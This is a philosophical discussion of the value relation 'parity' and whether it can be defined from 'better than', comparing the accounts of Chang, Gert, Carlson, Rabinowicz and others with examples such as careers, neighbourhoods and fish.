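Gert does not accept Chang's version either. As Rabinowicz points out, Gert agrees that two items can be comparable without standing in any of the standard relations. Gert had promised to define parity in terms of those relations, but he instead uses the idea of a mistake in choice. One item is better than another if it would be a mistake not to choose it. Two items are on a par if it is not a mistake to choose either, and this may remain true after a slight improvement to one of them.

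### Chang's reply to Gert

Chang (2005), in *Parity, Interval Value, and Choice*, replied to Gert two years before Carlson first published his definition. She pointed out that Gert defines all the value relations in terms of mistakes, so parity is no more derivative than "better than". Similarly, if we could define every colour by its wavelength, red would still be a colour of the same sort as blue.

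Chang then considers definitions of the kind Gert had promised. If all items are comparable with each other, we can describe two items as on a par when neither is better and they are not equally good. Similarly, we can describe red as the colour that is not blue, green, orange and so on. This description fits only red, yet being red is not simply a matter of not being some other colour. According to Chang, even a description that necessarily fits the same cases need not tell us what something is. She adds that we could also define "better than" by exclusion, as "not worse, not equally good, and not on a par", and nobody would conclude from this that "better than" is not a basic relation.

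Carlson's definition differs from Chang's examples of definition by exclusion in two ways. Besides ruling out other relations, it requires a third item that is suitably related to the other two. It also works in only one direction, defining parity in terms of "better than", whereas exclusion can define any one of the four relations by ruling out the other three.

If we turn the two linked ladders of careers upside down, so that lower rungs are better, every item that was better than another becomes worse than it, but exactly the same pairs are on a par. The same is true of any ranking, because swapping "better" and "worse" in Carlson's definition only swaps its four patterns with one another. We therefore could not work out which of two other items is better from a complete list of the pairs that are on a par or equally good. Chang's definition of "better than" by exclusion avoids this problem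 only because it uses "worse than", which is "better than" with the items swapped.

The colour analogy is therefore weaker against Carlson than against Gert. Red has no priority over blue, whereas if Carlson is right, the facts about "better than" determine which items are on a par, but not vice versa. Chang's general point still holds, because a description can fit the right cases without telling us what parity is.

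### The case of "equally good"

"Better than" seems to have the same priority over "equally good", since we can arguably define equally good items as those that compare in the same way with every possible item. Chang reasons similarly in *Parity, Imprecise Comparability, and the Repugnant Conclusion*, where she suggests that a coffee with whiskey and a coffee with chocolate, though very different, could be equally enjoyable if enjoyment is so crude that any improvement to one would make it more enjoyable than the other. She also notes that we can express all three standard relations using only "at least as good as". For example, two items are equally good if each is at least as good as the other.

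If definable relations could not be basic, then "equally good" would not be basic either. That would suit a philosopher Chang imagines, who recognises only "better than" and "worse than". On a fishing trip, this philosopher meets someone who accepts the trichotomy thesis and argues for equality by pointing to a fish and its exact duplicate, which are surely comparable although neither is better. Replying that "equally good" is definable would not answer this argument. So someone who counts "equally good" as a third basic relation cannot refuse to count parity as a fourth merely because Carlson has defined it.

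### What does "basic" mean?

Chang, in *Value Incomparability and Incommensurability*, explains "basic" without mentioning definability. A set of value relations is basic if it exhausts the ways in which two items can be comparable in a given respect, and a relation is basic if it belongs to such a set. Carlson's definition does not make parity less basic in this sense. If some comparable pairs stand in none of the standard relations, we need parity or something like it to complete the set.

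This account counts too many relations as basic. If four relations exhaust comparability, then so do the same four together with "much better than", which would therefore also be basic. We could require that exactly one relation in the set hold from any item to any other item comparable with it. This excludes sets that contain both "better than" and "much better than", but it doesn't establish that there are four basic relations, because we could reduce the set to three by combining "equally good" and "on a par" into a single relation that holds whenever either of them does.

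Chang discusses a combined relation of this kind, which she calls "loosely equivalent to", and dismisses it as gerrymandered. Her dismissal seems right, since equality is transitive and parity is not. But it means that the number of basic relations depends on which relations are natural to distinguish, as well as on which sets are exhaustive. In this article she defines a basic relation differently, as one in terms of which we can naturally understand other relations. "Better than" clearly qualifies, because we understand "much better" and "slightly better" in terms of it. What we understand in terms of parity is less obvious, and Carlson's definition gives some reason to think that we should understand parity in terms of "better than".

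### Does "better than" explain parity?

It is harder to say whether Carlson's definition tells us what parity is, as "sharing a parent" tells us what siblings are. In a footnote, Chang groups his definition with several other accounts of parity. She takes none of them to claim that being on a par is essentially a matter of standing in one of the standard relations, though she is unsure whether the philosophers who proposed them would agree. Her comment does not quite address Carlson's definition, which does not say that two items on a par stand in a standard relation to each other. The question is whether being on a par consists in how the two items rank against *other* items.

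Carlson claims only to have found a necessary and sufficient condition, so he need not accept that stronger claim, and there is good reason to resist it. Whether a law career and a philosophy career are on a par should depend on what the two careers are like. It would be strange if their parity consisted in some third career, which perhaps nobody will ever have, being better than one of them and almost better than the other. The explanation more plausibly runs the other way, just as the same fish are better than a fish and its duplicate because the two are equally good. Carlson's definition is probably best understood as a test for parity, and the definition of "equally good" as a test for equality.

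In 2016, Derek Parfit also used third items to describe a relation he called imprecise equality. In the passage that Chang quotes, two things are imprecisely equally good if neither is better and there could be a third thing that is better or worse than one of them but not the other. Chang objects that this description also fits incomparable items, so Parfit would have to add that the two things are comparable. Carlson tries to avoid that addition by using "almost better than".

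Chang then argues that imprecise equality is really parity. "Imprecisely better" is a kind of "better", but "imprecisely equally good" is not a kind of "equally good", because it is not transitive and presumably nothing is imprecisely equal to itself. She concludes that it is a fourth relation of its own kind. Her argument shows that we can't get parity by qualifying one of the standard relations. But it doesn't rule out defining parity in terms of "better than", just as we can define "sibling" in terms of "parent" even though a sibling isn't a kind of parent.

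Chang's own explanations of parity start from what the items are like. Mozart and Michelangelo are creative in very different ways, so the difference between them has a size. Both are creative geniuses, so the difference favours neither. This partly explains what sets them apart, which her analogy with distance did not. However, one genius can be more creative than another, so the explanation works only if we already know that neither Mozart nor Michelangelo is more creative than the other.

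Since 2016, Chang has also explained parity using the distinction between the quantity and the quality of value. Carlson had argued that items that differ in quality would not be comparable in quantity. Chang combines quantity and quality in what she calls neighbourhoods of value. A very large number of middle-class lives is one neighbourhood, for example, and a vast number of lives at subsistence level is another. Some neighbourhoods are better than others, and some are on a par, like the Upper West Side and Soho as places to live. An extra coffee bar would improve the Upper West Side without making it better than Soho. If two neighbourhoods are on a par, every item in one is on a par with every item in the other. This explains parity between items by parity between neighbourhoods, so it does not define parity.

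Carlson's definition can accommodate this picture. Suppose that two neighbourhoods are on a par, that each has a best item and some worse ones, and that every other neighbourhood is better than both or worse than both. Everything better than the best item in one neighbourhood is then better than everything in the other. That best item is therefore almost better than any item in the other neighbourhood, and under the definition, the items below it are on a par with those items. This holds even where, as Chang thinks can happen, no increase in quantity alone would make an item in one neighbourhood better than an item in the other.

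### Rabinowicz's alternative

Andersson says that if parity is primitive, as Chang believes, then Carlson, Gert and Rabinowicz cannot have analysed her relation. This is correct if an analysis has to say what parity is. But a definition that only fits the right pairs is compatible with parity being primitive in that sense. Andersson adds that Chang may be mistaken. He considers Rabinowicz's account the most successful of the three and thinks it describes a relation very similar to the one Chang has in mind.

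Rabinowicz begins with preferences instead of "better than". One item is better than another if we are rationally required to prefer it, and two items are equally good if we are required to be indifferent between them. As before, they are on a par if we may prefer either one, and incomparable if we may neither prefer one nor be indifferent. Someone who neither prefers one item nor is indifferent sees reasons on both sides but does not balance them against each other, so if they have to choose, the conflict remains unresolved.

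This deals with one of Chang's objections to Gert, that his definitions of parity also fit incomparable items, since choosing either one isn't a mistake. It also puts parity on the same level as the standard relations, because it explains all of them in terms of permissible and required preferences. On Carlson's account, by contrast, "better than" is more basic than parity.

A person can prefer the first of two items, prefer the second, be indifferent between them, or have none of these attitudes. Each of these four options may be permissible or impermissible, and Rabinowicz assumes that at least one is permissible. This gives 2⁴ − 1 = 15 combinations, each a possible value relation. "Better than", "worse than", "equally good" and "incomparable" each cover one combination, in which only one option is permissible. Parity covers four, because it requires both preferences to be permissible but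 allows each of the other two options to be permissible or not.

That leaves seven combinations. For example, it might be permissible to prefer the law career to the philosophy career or to be indifferent, but not to prefer philosophy. The two careers would then be comparable, but they would not be on a par or stand in any of the standard relations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Rabinowicz regards these combinations only as logical possibilities, and that other factors may rule some of them out. If the combination in this example can occur, Chang's four relations do not cover every way in which two items can be comparable.

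Rabinowicz also argues that parity cannot be defined in terms of the standard relations. An example shows why, using three careers: a law career, the same career with an extra $1,000, and a philosophy career. Suppose first that exactly two preference orderings are permissible. One ranks both law careers above the philosophy career, the other ranks both below it, and each ranks the better-paid law career above the original. The better-paid law career is then better than the original, none of the three is otherwise better than another, and the philosophy career is on a par with both law careers. Now suppose that only one ordering is permissible, which ranks the better-paid law career above the original and leaves the philosophy career unranked. The facts about "better than" are the same as before, but the philosophy career is now incomparable with both law careers.

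We can do this with any partial ranking, including the linked ladders, by permitting either every way of filling in the gaps or none. Rabinowicz acknowledges that his argument depends on analysing value in terms of preferences, which Carlson does not do. Carlson could reply that a(0) and b(0) cannot really be incomparable on the linked ladders, but he would need the chaining argument and his assumptions about superior items and finite chains. Rabinowicz needs none of these, but he has to assume that reason can require or permit preferences and that being better consists in being what reason requires us to prefer.

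Chang calls this the most detailed model that makes room for parity, but says that we might reject the view of value behind it. In her reply to Gert, she argues that how items compare is a separate question from how we should respond to them. If calling an option "better" simply meant that it would be a mistake not to choose it, it would be incoherent to say that we may sometimes settle for an option that is good enough. Chang does not believe that we may settle in this way, but she doubts that a definition can refute those who do.

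Rabinowicz responds with the case of a hotel manager who gives a poor family an ordinary room instead of the presidential suite. The suite is better as accommodation, but considered as shelter, the room may be at least as good. The manager's choice therefore need not involve preferring a worse option to a better one in the same respect. This explains the hotel case, but it does not answer someone who thinks we may settle for less in the very respect that matters to us.

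Johan Gustafsson raises a different problem, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, by arguing that the case for parity between values applies equally to preferences. If Chang's argument is sound, there may also be a fourth preference relation, besides preferring, dispreferring and being indifferent. Rabinowicz's list of attitudes would then be incomplete, and he would need a preference relation much like parity to explain parity.
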